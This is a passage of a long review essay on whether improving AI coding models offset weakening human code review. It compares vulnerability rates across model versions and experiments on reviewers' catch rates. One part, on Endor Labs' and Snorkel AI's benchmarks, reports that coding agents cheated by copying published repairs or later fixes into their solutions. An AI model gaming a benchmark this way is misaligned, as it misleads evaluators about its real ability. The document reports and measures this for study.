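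*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reports that occasionally handing an automated task back to the person helps counter complacency. For programmers, that might mean writing some of the code themselves.

### Inserting artificial targets

Low sensitivity and a high criterion call for different remedies. Reviewers who cannot tell a faulty change from a sound one need more knowledge, clearer code or better tests. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes a way to build such knowledge, by teaching novices to recognise 14 categories of harmless items. Reviewers who could recognise the error but object too rarely, or stop reading too early, need a reason to expect more errors. Telling them to be more suspicious would lower the criterion but also cause more false alarms.

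People's search habits are hard to change. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts, including making people wait before they answered and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the display they had not looked at. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods in 2007. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these bursts also raised false alarms.

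Many countries require airports to use a related method, Threat Image Projection. The system adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and tells screeners when they have spotted a fake. It is mainly used to train and monitor screeners, but it might also keep them alert. Becker and colleagues tested the idea with students who searched for a letter T among Ls, where 10% of the displays contained a T. Mixing 50 extra displays with a T into 250 ordinary ones, and giving feedback on the extra ones, helped the students find more of the ordinary Ts without causing more false alarms.

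In another experiment, the students searched for both T and O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Further tests suggested that the extra displays helped by making targets seem more common, not by providing feedback. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

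A software team could plant bugs in some of the changes it reviews, which would also let it measure the catch rate. But the students' extra displays raised the share with a T from 10% to 25%, and to match that increase, a team would have to add one faulty change for every five real ones, then make sure it removed every planted bug. The planted bugs would also have to resemble the model's own. If the model's remaining errors are mostly misunderstandings of the task, planting simple slips could draw reviewers' attention away from them.

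### How far this applies to code review

No experiment appears to have varied how often code contains bugs while keeping the bugs the same. Studies of code review do suggest that reviewers' attention declines during a review. According to *Does Order Matter?* (2026), reviewers often pay less attention to the later parts of a change. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 participants reviewed a change that contained two bugs. The position of the file affected whether they found one bug but had no significant effect for the other. About three quarters of the participants believed that position made no difference.

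*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a vulnerability with reviews that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to catch a vulnerability when the review took longer, and less likely when the change touched more directories or when they had done more reviews. These results fit the idea that people stop looking too soon, but the researchers did not control who reviewed what, so experienced reviewers may have received harder changes.

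Code review also differs from these search tasks in ways that should weaken the effect. Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered in under three seconds on average and knew what a tool looks like, whereas a reviewer may have to work out what the code is supposed to do before they can recognise an error. Reviewers can also run tests, and a test that exposes a bug does so no matter how rare bugs are. But reviewers still have to decide when to stop reading or testing, and they cannot tell from the code when they have found the last bug. Expecting few errors is a sensible reason to stop earlier, as it was for Lijo's checker.

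That expectation may be wrong, because reviewers cannot observe the error rate and may go by a model's reputation. If a new model made half as many errors, but reviewers reacted as strongly as people in the 2005 experiment did to targets that were 50 times rarer, more than twice as many errors would escape as before.

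## How error rates in generated code have changed across model versions

Whether weaker review can outweigh better code depends partly on how fast the error rate falls. Researchers have measured this mostly for vulnerabilities, the errors an attacker can exploit, because they can test for them by attacking the finished program.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared code from 32 models by seven developers. Google and OpenAI keep their models' weights private, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax let anyone download theirs. The study covered three successive versions from each developer, plus smaller, cheaper models where these existed. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks, for a total of 380,800.

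The tasks come from CWEval, a benchmark that covers 31 types of weakness in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. The model gets the beginning of a file, with a comment describing what a function should do, and writes the function. The prompt doesn't mention security, but each task makes a particular weakness easy to introduce. One set of tests checks whether the program does its job, and another runs it on an input designed to exploit the weakness.

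### Working code and secure code

Santos de Moura and colleagues use two measures. The functionality-security gap is the share of programs that work minus the share that work and also withstand the attack. If the model gets one attempt per task, the gap is simply the share of all its programs that work but are insecure. The conditional vulnerability rate leaves out the programs that don't work:

conditional vulnerability rate = (working programs − working and secure programs) / working programs

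The two measures can move quite differently, as Google's largest models show. The figures below follow from the published gaps and pass rates.

| Per 100 programs | Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the functional tests | 31 | 6 |
| Work but are insecure (the gap) | 31 | 28 |
| Work and are secure | 38 | 66 |
| Insecure share of working programs | 45% | 30% |

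Over two years, the share of programs that failed functional tests fell by about 80%, while the share that passed but were insecure fell by only about 10%. This resembles the earlier example, in which a new model made 90% fewer easy errors but only 20% fewer hard ones. Functional failures are the easy errors here because ordinary testing reveals them. Insecure programs that passed the tests made up half of all faulty programs from Gemini 1.5 Pro and about four fifths of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

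For code review, the conditional rate is usually the better measure. Agents test their code before they submit it, so reviewers mostly see working programs, and the conditional rate is then the error rate p for vulnerabilities. The gap measures how many vulnerable changes reach review per 100 tasks people give the model. A model that solves more tasks also submits more changes, so the gap can stay the same while p falls.

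### How fast the gap narrows

OpenAI's models improved most, with their gap falling by a factor of 2.3, from 0.30 for GPT-4o (May 2024) to 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026). Reviewers who initially missed half of the vulnerabilities could not cancel out this gain even if they came to miss all of them, because their miss rate would only double. But the whole improvement had come by August 2025, when GPT-5 was released with a gap of about 0.10. GPT-5.6 Sol was no better and perhaps slightly worse.

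Google's gap barely changed between its first and newest versions, and the difference is not statistically significant. In the five model families that anyone can download, the gap fell by 0.04 to 0.09 over five to sixteen months. None halved its gap, since the smallest gap among the newest models is still 0.13.

Weaker review can easily cancel gains of this size. If the gap narrows from 0.25 to 0.20, reviewers' miss rate only has to rise from 40% to 50% for as many vulnerabilities to escape as before.

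In every family, the newest large model wrote more programs that were both working and secure on CWEval than the first one did. That is good evidence of real progress, but CWEval is older than most of these models, and its tasks may have been in their training data, which would exaggerate the improvement.

Santos de Moura and colleagues also calculated the gap for 50 attempts per task, as the share of tasks for which a model produces at least one working program but no secure one. By this measure, Google's gap did narrow significantly. The gaps of Qwen (Alibaba's family), Z.ai and Moonshot widened at the middle version and then narrowed again, which a comparison of only the oldest and newest models would miss. The middle versions had apparently lost the ability to solve some tasks securely.

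Switching to a cheaper model can also make a team's code less secure. DeepSeek V4 Flash writes working programs nearly as often as the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro, but fewer of them are secure, so functional tests would not reveal the drop in security. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 worst weakness types. But Google's small Gemini 3.7 Flash had a narrower gap between working and secure programs than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

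### "Smarter, but not safer"

In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the same 119 tasks. They defined the functionality-security gap and tracked it across four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, with ten programs per task.

Their results are more encouraging than their title suggests. They call the improvement in GPT and Claude marginal, at about 5 percentage points, but that is the size of one early upgrade in each family, such as GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. Between the first version and the last, GPT's gap narrowed by 21.6 points and Claude Sonnet's by 12.9. With one attempt per task, GPT's gap fell from 0.36 to 0.14, similar to the drop that Santos de Moura and colleagues measured. GPT-5.2, the newest GPT model in the study, ran with its reasoning turned off, so the result may understate the performance its users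 get.

The studies disagree mainly about models that anyone can download. Cannavale and colleagues found that Llama's gap did not narrow significantly and took this as a sign that open models stagnate, but one model family is too little to generalise from. Santos de Moura and colleagues found significant improvement in all five of their open families, and the gap they found in Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as wide as Llama 4 Scout's.

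Some older comparisons found no steady improvement. In one, described by Santos de Moura and colleagues, Elgedawy and colleagues gave AI products based on GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nine programming tasks for an online shop. They repeated the test three times between November 2023 and March 2025. By the end, every product could produce working code after some requests for revision, but the number of vulnerabilities had not fallen consistently. The test had only nine tasks, and companies change both the models and the software around them. The researchers also relied on manual review and a static scanner, which has its own flaws.

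### What a static scanner measures

A static scanner searches code, without running it, for patterns that its rules define as insecure. Many studies of AI-written code use one because it takes much less work than writing an attack for every task.

The measured error rate can depend more on the choice of tasks and detector than on the model. In the best-known early study, Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot complete code in 54 scenarios and found 40% of the results vulnerable, according to *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025). That version of Copilot was based on GPT-3, and the figure is now out of date. On another benchmark, SecurityEval, Santos de Moura and colleagues report that people who inspected Copilot's code by hand found the targeted weakness in 74% of samples, while the scanner CodeQL found it in only 18% of the same samples.

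A scanner can miss some types of weakness entirely. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven AI tools, most of them from 2024, with prompts designed to elicit 12 types of weakness. The scanner, CodeQL, found no instances of six of these types, and it had no rule for three of those six. The researchers used GPT-4o to look for the six types instead, but it is also an imperfect detector.

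A scanner can also distort a trend. Suppose it flags 25% of vulnerable programs and 10% of secure ones. If 40% of a model's programs are vulnerable, the scanner flags 16% of all programs. If a better model reduces the vulnerable share to 20%, the scanner flags 13%, so the measured rate falls by less than a fifth even though the real rate has halved. The measured rate can also fall faster than the real one if a newer model avoids the patterns in the scanner's rules but still makes errors that the rules don't cover.

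This may partly explain why the security company Veracode, which runs its own scanner on code from each new generation of models, sees no progress. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts the average share of tasks with secure code at about 56%, unchanged over four years and more than 100 models. The best model in the summer of 2026, GPT-5.5, reached 68%, while six of the eleven new models scored between 50% and 53%. The average for each generation also depends on how many weak models it includes, so it can stay flat while the leading models improve.

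But even among the best models, Veracode finds slow progress. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* puts GPT-5.6 Sol only two points above GPT-5.5 overall, though 15 points above it in Python. Veracode sells tools for finding insecure code, so it has a commercial interest in reporting bad news. Still, its figures and the attack tests both show that easy errors have become rare much faster than vulnerabilities have. In Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), more than 95% of the code had correct syntax, but only 55% of the tasks yielded code that passed the security scan.

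Scanner counts also mix serious findings with trivial ones. In *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026) added security instructions to the prompts for 424 tasks. In GPT-4o's code, high-severity findings fell from 20.8% to 13.6%, but low-severity ones rose from 32% to 43.5%. A plain count would have hidden the drop in high-severity findings, which matters to users. The instructions also sometimes led the model to remove or rewrite something the task had explicitly asked for, which can be an error even if the code passes the scan.

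*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) reports scans of code by a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8. The scanners flagged defects in the code for about two thirds of 600 tasks and security problems in about one third. These rates do not apply to ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks on which earlier code had many problems.

### Whole applications and real projects

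Agents now do much more than write single functions. *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) had models write complete web application backends, the code that runs on the server, for 392 tasks. Attacks succeeded against around half of the backends that passed the functional tests.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on adding 186 features to real Python projects. The reference solutions average 175 lines. The agent with the most working solutions, Claude 4 Sonnet in a program called SWE-agent, passed the functional tests on 57% of tasks but passed the security tests as well on only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. This is far worse than the results for single functions, but these tasks are unusually easy to get wrong. The researchers chose features that a human programmer had first written with a vulnerability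 and later repaired, so the human error rate on these tasks was 100% by design.

Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on one measure, the share of secure solutions among the tasks that all the models solved (21.4% compared with 30.4%). Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 of the tasks with any one agent program, so the difference is at most about three tasks per program and may be due to chance.

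The more important change is that Gemini 3 Pro solved many more tasks than the older model. In the agent program OpenHands, working solutions rose from 19.9% to 50.5% of tasks, but solutions that were also secure rose only from 8.1% to 10.8%. Working but insecure solutions therefore rose from 11.8% to 39.7%. On many of these tasks, the newer model's code passes the functional tests and goes to review with a vulnerability in it, whereas the older model's code would have failed the tests and a team would have had no reason to accept it.

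Later models show the same pattern. Endor Labs, which sells security software for coding agents, extended this test to 200 tasks and publishes the results in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The table shows results for Anthropic's models in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent program. The figures for Fable 5 come from Compagna (2026), and those for Fable 5.1 come from *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026).

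| Per 100 tasks | Working | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Insecure share of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3 | 6.1 | 39.2 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7 | 8.4 | 60.3 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | 10.6 | 67.6 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 16.8 | 59.7 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7 | 14.5 | 59.2 | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.8 | 19.0 | 40.8 | 68% |
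| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2 | 37.4 | 49.8 | 57% |

The share of working solutions that were vulnerable hardly changed between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, then fell by a third between Opus 4.6, which Endor Labs tested in March 2026, and Fable 5.1, which it tested around the start of September. That is fast progress, but Fable 5.1 still produced more vulnerable working solutions than Sonnet 4 (50 per 100 tasks, compared with 39) because it solved almost twice as many tasks. In the formula, N grew by a larger factor than p shrank. If a team sent every working solution to review, and reviewers caught the same share of vulnerabilities as before, 27% more vulnerabilities would get past review.

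That comparison holds the number of tasks fixed. A team that would otherwise have kept trying or written the feature by hand would also have produced some vulnerable changes that way.

The agent program affects the results about as much as the model does. When Fable 5 ran in Cursor instead of Claude Code, its share of secure solutions rose from 19% to 29%, according to Endor Labs. Models may also score well by remembering repairs, because the projects and their repairs are public. Endor Labs lowered some initially strong scores, especially for Opus 4.8, partly after finding more ways that agents had cheated. Some solutions contained long comments copied word for word from the published repair, or a vulnerability's catalogue number that appeared nowhere in the task. Endor Labs excludes such cases, but a model can also remember a repair without leaving evidence.

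OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished just behind Fable 5.1. None of these security tests includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

### Errors other than vulnerabilities

Other kinds of errors also seem to be slowly getting rarer, at least on hard tasks. SWE-Bench Pro tests models on programming problems from real projects. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 51.4% of them and Opus 4.6 solved 56.7% in the same set-up, so the failure rate fell from 49% to 43%. Here, too, the agent program matters about as much as a new model version. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in a plain terminal and 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex.

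A project's own tests may be less thorough than a benchmark's, so they would catch some of these failures before review and miss others. The "tasteful solve rate" in Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* is closer to a reviewer's judgement, because it counts only solutions that show the correctness and taste of a senior engineer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 39.3%, GPT-6 Astra 36.8% and Fable 5.1 34.7%. Fable 5 also scored 34.7%, although the upgrade to 5.1 nearly doubled the share of secure solutions in Endor Labs' test. Snorkel AI removed five tasks from the score because models kept cheating on them, for example by copying the fix from a newer release of the software.

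Snorkel AI also tests models on programs whose requirements keep changing, using 36 problems divided into 196 steps. GPT-5.2 solved 21.9% of the steps and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32.1%. The results depend heavily on the scoring rule. Snorkel AI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 69% of the steps by the most lenient of three scores and 16% by the strictest, so a model can get the main function right in most steps and still fail some of the other tests.

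### Which vulnerabilities remain

The averages hide large differences between types of weakness. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that many types became rarer as models improved, but some did not change and some came back.

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side request forgery | A user can make the program contact a server of the user's choice | Rarer in every family |
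| Cross-site scripting | A user's text reaches a web page and runs there as code | Gone in OpenAI's largest model, unchanged in Qwen |
| Log injection | A user can forge entries in the program's log | Near 100% in every family |
| HTTP response splitting | A user can change the reply that the program sends to a browser | Near 100% in every family except OpenAI's |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption | A user can keep the program busy until it stops responding | More common in the largest models of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek |
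| Integer overflow | A number becomes too large for the space reserved for it | Almost absent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, common in Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Out-of-bounds read | The program reads memory beyond the data it should use | Absent in GPT-4o, present in OpenAI's newest models |

The rates are percentages of working programs. Because the log injection rate stays near 100% while the rates for other types decline, log injection makes up a growing share of the remaining vulnerabilities.

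The types of weakness that came back matter most here, because they can raise escapes per change even if reviewers stay as good as before. Several types have only one or two tasks each, so the results are weak evidence of how common a weakness is in general, but the researchers inspected code by hand and found specific causes. In the task on resource consumption, code from older models searched a text for the exact phrase the user typed. Code from the newest models treats the phrase as a regular expression, a notation for describing patterns. This makes the function more flexible, but an attacker can supply a pattern that takes extremely long to match.

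Cannavale and colleagues also found that out-of-bounds reads had returned. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made none in working code, but Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 made them in every working program they wrote for tasks testing that weakness. The researchers' explanation is that older models wrote conservative code, while newer ones attempt clever optimisations in C and C++ and make subtle mistakes in handling memory. If they are right, this is a case of new weaknesses arriving with new abilities.

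The programming language and its libraries also affect which errors remain. One weakness in the tests is a digital signature check that lets the sender choose which signing method counts. It occurred in 73% of working Go programs but only 4% of working Python programs, because the usual Python library requires the programmer to name a method before it checks a signature. Another weakness, unsafe data loading, occurred in 80% of working Python programs for one group of tasks, mostly through the unsafe loader that the prompt had already imported. It occurred in none of the JavaScript programs, where the loader is safe by default. The same model can therefore leave reviewers a very different mix of errors in different projects.

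### Are the remaining errors hard to see?

Log injection is a good test case. A typical insecure program builds its log entry with a line like this:

`f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"`

This line writes a user's message to the log without first removing line breaks. A log usually has one entry per line, so any text after a line break in the message will look like a separate entry, and an attacker can use this to fake events. The line looks correct and a test with an ordinary message will pass, so a reviewer has to notice that a step is missing.

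In the programs open to response splitting, the code often checks a header's type carefully but then uses its value without removing line breaks. A reviewer who sees the careful check may well assume that the rest is fine. Many of the other common weaknesses are also omissions, such as not checking that a file path stays inside the permitted folder or not sanitizing a user's text before putting it on a web page.

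Zhao and colleagues describe a subtler omission by Claude 4 Sonnet, which had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a widely used web framework. If an account has no usable password, the secure version runs a dummy check anyway, so that the reply takes about as long as usual. Claude's version returned immediately, and an attacker who measures the delay can work out which usernames exist. Returning early when there is nothing to check is normally good style, so a reviewer might even approve of it.

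Some evidence suggests that programmers find omissions hard to spot. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* describes a questionnaire answered by 34 practitioners and researchers who use AI to write code. They considered most bugs easy to identify, syntax errors the easiest, but had difficulty with misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases. These are opinions from a small group, and nobody tested whether the respondents could find such bugs.

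AI-written code may also be more prone to omissions. Improta and colleagues compared 787,562 human-written functions with AI versions written by older GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models. The AI versions had about half as many lines and half as many branches, the points where a program chooses between courses of action. Some of that difference is probably because the AI code is simpler, which helps a reviewer. But error handling and input checks also consist largely of branches, and a short function without them can look cleaner than a longer one that has them.

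Warning a model about security weaknesses usually helps only a little. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid, its share of working and secure solutions rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the model had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, that share rose to 14.5%, but the share of working solutions fell from 57% to 50%. Yan and colleagues had models write their own warnings before writing the code, which reduced the targeted weaknesses by 12.4% in GPT-4o but by only 1.9% on average. So at least in these older models, many omissions had causes other than the lack of a reminder.

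Some of the remaining errors, however, are not hard to see. An unsafe loader appears in the code under a name that a reviewer can look up and a scanner can flag. Even log injection is easy to confirm once someone thinks of it. A reviewer who has learned to check every line that writes to a log could find most cases in seconds, without understanding the rest of the program.

An error that almost every model makes is not necessarily one that people will miss. The models in these tests received no security instructions, and they may all have learned the same bad habit from the same public code. The benchmarks are also biased toward errors that experts already recognise, since someone had to know about a weakness to write the attack that reveals it. They exclude errors that nobody has thought to test for, which are probably the hardest for a reviewer to find.

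## How many planted bugs human reviewers find

How far escaped errors can rise depends on reviewers' initial catch rate, which nobody can observe directly in everyday work. Researchers instead plant bugs in code, give it to programmers to review, and check which bugs they report.

The share of reviewers who find a planted bug depends heavily on the bug. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 people, most of them experienced programmers, reviewed about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. Eighty of them reviewed a version that pasted text from a user straight into a database command, which lets an attacker type in commands of their own (SQL injection). The other 66 reviewed a version that accepted a number from the user without checking its range, so a negative number gave the user an unintended advantage. In the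 first group, 65% found the bug, compared with only 21% in the second.

Both errors come from trusting a user's input, and the same kind of check prevents both. But SQL injection is a textbook attack, and many reviewers who found it said it was common and easy to notice. The unchecked number doesn't look like a known attack, so a reviewer has to think about what would happen if somebody entered −5. If a model made the two errors equally often, these reviewers would catch 43% of them. If a better model stopped making the SQL injection error but kept making the other, the catch rate would halve to 21%, even though fewer errors would get past the reviewers.

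The researchers then warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. Of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number, only seven did, and eight said they had mistaken another planted bug for the vulnerability. In total, 60 of the 146 participants never found the vulnerability in their code. A warning seems to help people who know about an error but were not thinking of it, and to do much less for people who would not recognise the error anyway.

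### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

Their next experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested whether reviewers do better when asked to think about security from the start. The researchers planted two vulnerabilities in 160 lines of Java code that registers website users. When a database command failed, the program copied the whole command into an error log, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. The program also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

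| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general checklist of 22 items | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a checklist of 7 items relevant to this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Across both vulnerabilities, the simple instruction raised the catch rate from 12% to 54%, a factor of about 4.4, and lowered the miss rate from 88% to 46%. Braz and colleagues describe the instructed reviewers as eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio.

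If a team's reviewers normally look for security problems but stop because they trust a new model, and if the loss is as large as the gain in the experiment, their miss rate will grow by a factor of 1.9, which would almost cancel a halving of the error rate. The researchers varied the reviewers' instructions, not their trust, so the experiment doesn't show whether trust has this effect. But a shift of attention can evidently make reviewers miss many more problems even when they are as skilled as before.

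The password in the log also resembles log injection, which nearly every model still leaves in its code. In both cases the faulty line looks like routine logging unless the reviewer thinks about what the logged text might contain. Only one of the 33 uninstructed reviewers noticed the password, and that person worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs. Other reviewers said they had been concentrating on things like structure and readability. One who missed the outdated scrambling said, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment."

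The checklists made no significant difference, not even the short one with items that pointed to the two vulnerabilities. Some reviewers said the list made them look again at a line they had passed over. But an item about weak scrambling methods is little help to someone who thinks MD5 is strong, and several reviewers who missed that vulnerability said they lacked the knowledge to spot it. Two security engineers who tried out the task for the researchers found both vulnerabilities before reading the checklist. For errors of this kind, choosing reviewers who know security could therefore raise the catch rate well beyond what the instruction achieved.

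The experiment measured detection but not whether the instruction also led to more false alarms. An older result suggests that it might have. In a 2013 experiment that Braz and colleagues cite, 30 developers searched a small web application for seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experience did not reliably help. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which would be expected if developers differ partly in how readily they report a problem.

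### Tests and other people's comments

Reviewers also miss most ordinary bugs. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) had 92 participants, most of them developers, review changes to a Pac-Man game. Each change contained four or five bugs, such as a copy-and-paste mistake or a wrong boundary check, and a few maintainability problems, such as a misleading name. Some reviewers saw the automated tests first, some the main code first, and some only the main code.

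| Order | Bugs found in the main code | Bugs found in the tests | Maintainability problems found in the main code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first | 28% | 40% | 8% |
| Main code first | 33% | 17% | 21% |
| Main code only | 28% | | 18% |

Reviewers who started with the tests found more than twice as many bugs in the tests but fewer maintainability problems in the main code. They spent about seven minutes on a review whichever part they saw first, so the order mainly changed what they paid attention to.

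Reviewers caught between 28% and 33% of the bugs in the main code whether or not they had tests to read, and the differences were not statistically significant. This slightly weakens the hope that better models will make errors easier to find by writing more thorough tests. But the tests in this experiment contained bugs themselves, and reviewers read them without running them. Running a good test can reveal an error that a reader would miss.

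Agents often write the tests for their own code, so the 17% is worrying. In a survey by the same researchers, only 18% of developers said they always or almost always start a review with the tests, and many considered tests less important than the main code. A test based on the same mistaken assumption as the code will pass, and a reviewer who reads the tests last and quickly is unlikely to notice.

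A comment from another reviewer can also redirect attention. In a later experiment, *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), 85 developers reviewed code with or without an existing comment about one bug. The researchers expected the comment to help reviewers find a second bug of the same type but distract them from a bug of another type. The comment made no difference for three of the four bugs studied.

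The exception was a missing check for null, a value that means "nothing here" and can crash a program that expects something. Reviewers who saw a comment about one instance were much more likely to find another, and no less likely to find the other type of bug. Like the security instruction, the comment helped with an error that reviewers could recognise but did not usually look for. This suggests that if a new model tends to make a new kind of mistake, one reviewer who spots it can, with little effort, help the others find it by alerting them.

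### How much the miss rate could grow

For reviewers who had no special instructions, the experiments give the following ceilings, 1 / (1 − c₀), on the growth in the miss rate.

| Planted bug | Initial catch rate | Largest possible growth in the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Password in an error log | 3% | 1.03 |
| Outdated scrambling of passwords | 21% | 1.3 |
| Unchecked number | 21% | 1.3 |
| Bugs in the Pac-Man game's main code, on average | 28% to 33% | 1.4 to 1.5 |
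| Wrong handling of an unusual case in the holiday program | 52% | 2.1 |
| SQL injection | 65% | 2.9 |

For the first four rows, halving the error rate would reduce escapes even if reviewers caught nothing. If reviewers initially catch 30% of bugs, a model that makes 31% fewer errors cannot raise escapes per change, however far the catch rate falls. The password in the log is an extreme case, because uninstructed reviewers found it so rarely that almost any reduction in the model's error rate would prevent more escapes than they did.

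These rates are for single reviewers, but teams often have more than one. Spadini and colleagues cite a study of three popular open-source projects in which three to five people took part in each review. If two reviewers each independently catch 30% of errors, together they catch 51%, close to the 50% that Jones reports for informal peer review. In practice the second reviewer would add less, because people tend to miss the same hard errors. But a team with several attentive reviewers starts with a higher catch rate than the table suggests, so its rate can fall further.

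### Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code

Labeling code as AI-written might change how carefully people read it if they trust or distrust AI in general. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*. They asked 28 participants, mostly students, to find and repair errors in three Java projects that contained code by GitHub Copilot. Copilot made the errors itself, such as giving a lion feathers, but the researchers had worded their requests to produce several types of error.

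Half the participants were told that Copilot had written the code, and they repaired 57.7% of the errors. The others repaired 44.6%, and 11 of these 14 said afterwards that they had not realised an AI was involved. The informed group did better on eight of the twelve errors, equally well on three and worse on one. They also searched more, used Copilot more often and reported a higher mental workload, which fits the idea that being told made them more careful.

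The failure rate was therefore about 1.3 times as high without the label. Even if a better reputation for AI eliminated the extra care, the rise in the failure rate would be too small to cancel a halving of the error rate. With only 14 people in each group, though, the effect's size is very uncertain. The success rate also combines catching an error with repairing it, and the informed group's extra use of Copilot may have helped mainly with the repairs.

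*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 385 participants reviewed a code change and decided whether to accept a proposed revision to it. Some revisions were correct and some were wrong, and each was labeled as written by a person or by an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on the participants' decisions.

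Accepting a wrong revision lets an error through, so this experiment comes closer to measuring a miss rate than the Copilot experiment does. Because the researchers controlled whether the revision was correct, they could also distinguish misplaced trust from misplaced suspicion. The label may still have a small effect, but this result is stronger evidence than one from 28 people.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) studied 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each reviewed the same four pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews. The code came with a note listing the author's rank, junior or senior, and whether the author had used AI. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they wrote.

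This experiment measured opinions and the number of comments. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, taken from the experiments by Spadini and colleagues, but the researchers did not score which engineers found them. The result is therefore weak evidence about the catch rate, because two reviewers can each leave three comments and give the same rating even if one has found a serious bug and the other has only complained about names.

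Reviewers' attitudes to AI may change as they start using it. Butler and colleagues describe a study at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Almost all of that penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. At Microsoft, 98% of the participants used AI to write code, and the data rule out a penalty as large as the one at the Chinese company. If suspicion of AI made Tang's participants more careful, the spread of AI may remove that benefit. But these studies covered different groups of people, and nobody followed the same reviewers as they got used to AI.

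The engineers did rate identical code as slightly worse, less readable and less secure when the note named a junior author. People might treat a model with a strong reputation like a senior colleague, but none of the three experiments tested that. Their labels distinguished AI from human work, or AI use from no AI use, whereas a reviewer whose team has just switched to a much better model also knows that the new model is better.

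### Complex code

In the experiment with 385 participants, the complexity of the code mattered more than the label. People accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex, whether the label named a person or an AI. The researchers had expected this because complex code is harder to keep in mind, so people are more tempted to accept an existing suggestion.

If people give a better model harder tasks, reviewers may face more errors than on the old tasks and miss a larger share of those errors, even if they are as attentive as before.

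A better model may also write simpler code for the same task, which would make it easier to review. Whether reviewers see more or less complex code after a switch therefore depends on how much harder the new tasks are and how the model writes, both of which a team could measure.

### Comments and polish

Of Tang's 28 participants, 11 praised the style and readability of AI-written code, and some thought it had better names and more detailed comments than most human code. They said its errors were mostly in the logic. Such code would mislead a reviewer who takes tidiness as a sign of careful thought.

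Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, tested how comments affect programmers' adoption of AI code. They asked 173 programmers to solve a short JavaScript problem alone, then showed them an AI's solution, with or without comments, and let them revise their own. The researchers measured adoption by comparing the final program with the AI's. They had predicted that comments would increase adoption, and found that comments significantly influenced it regardless of the programmer's expertise.

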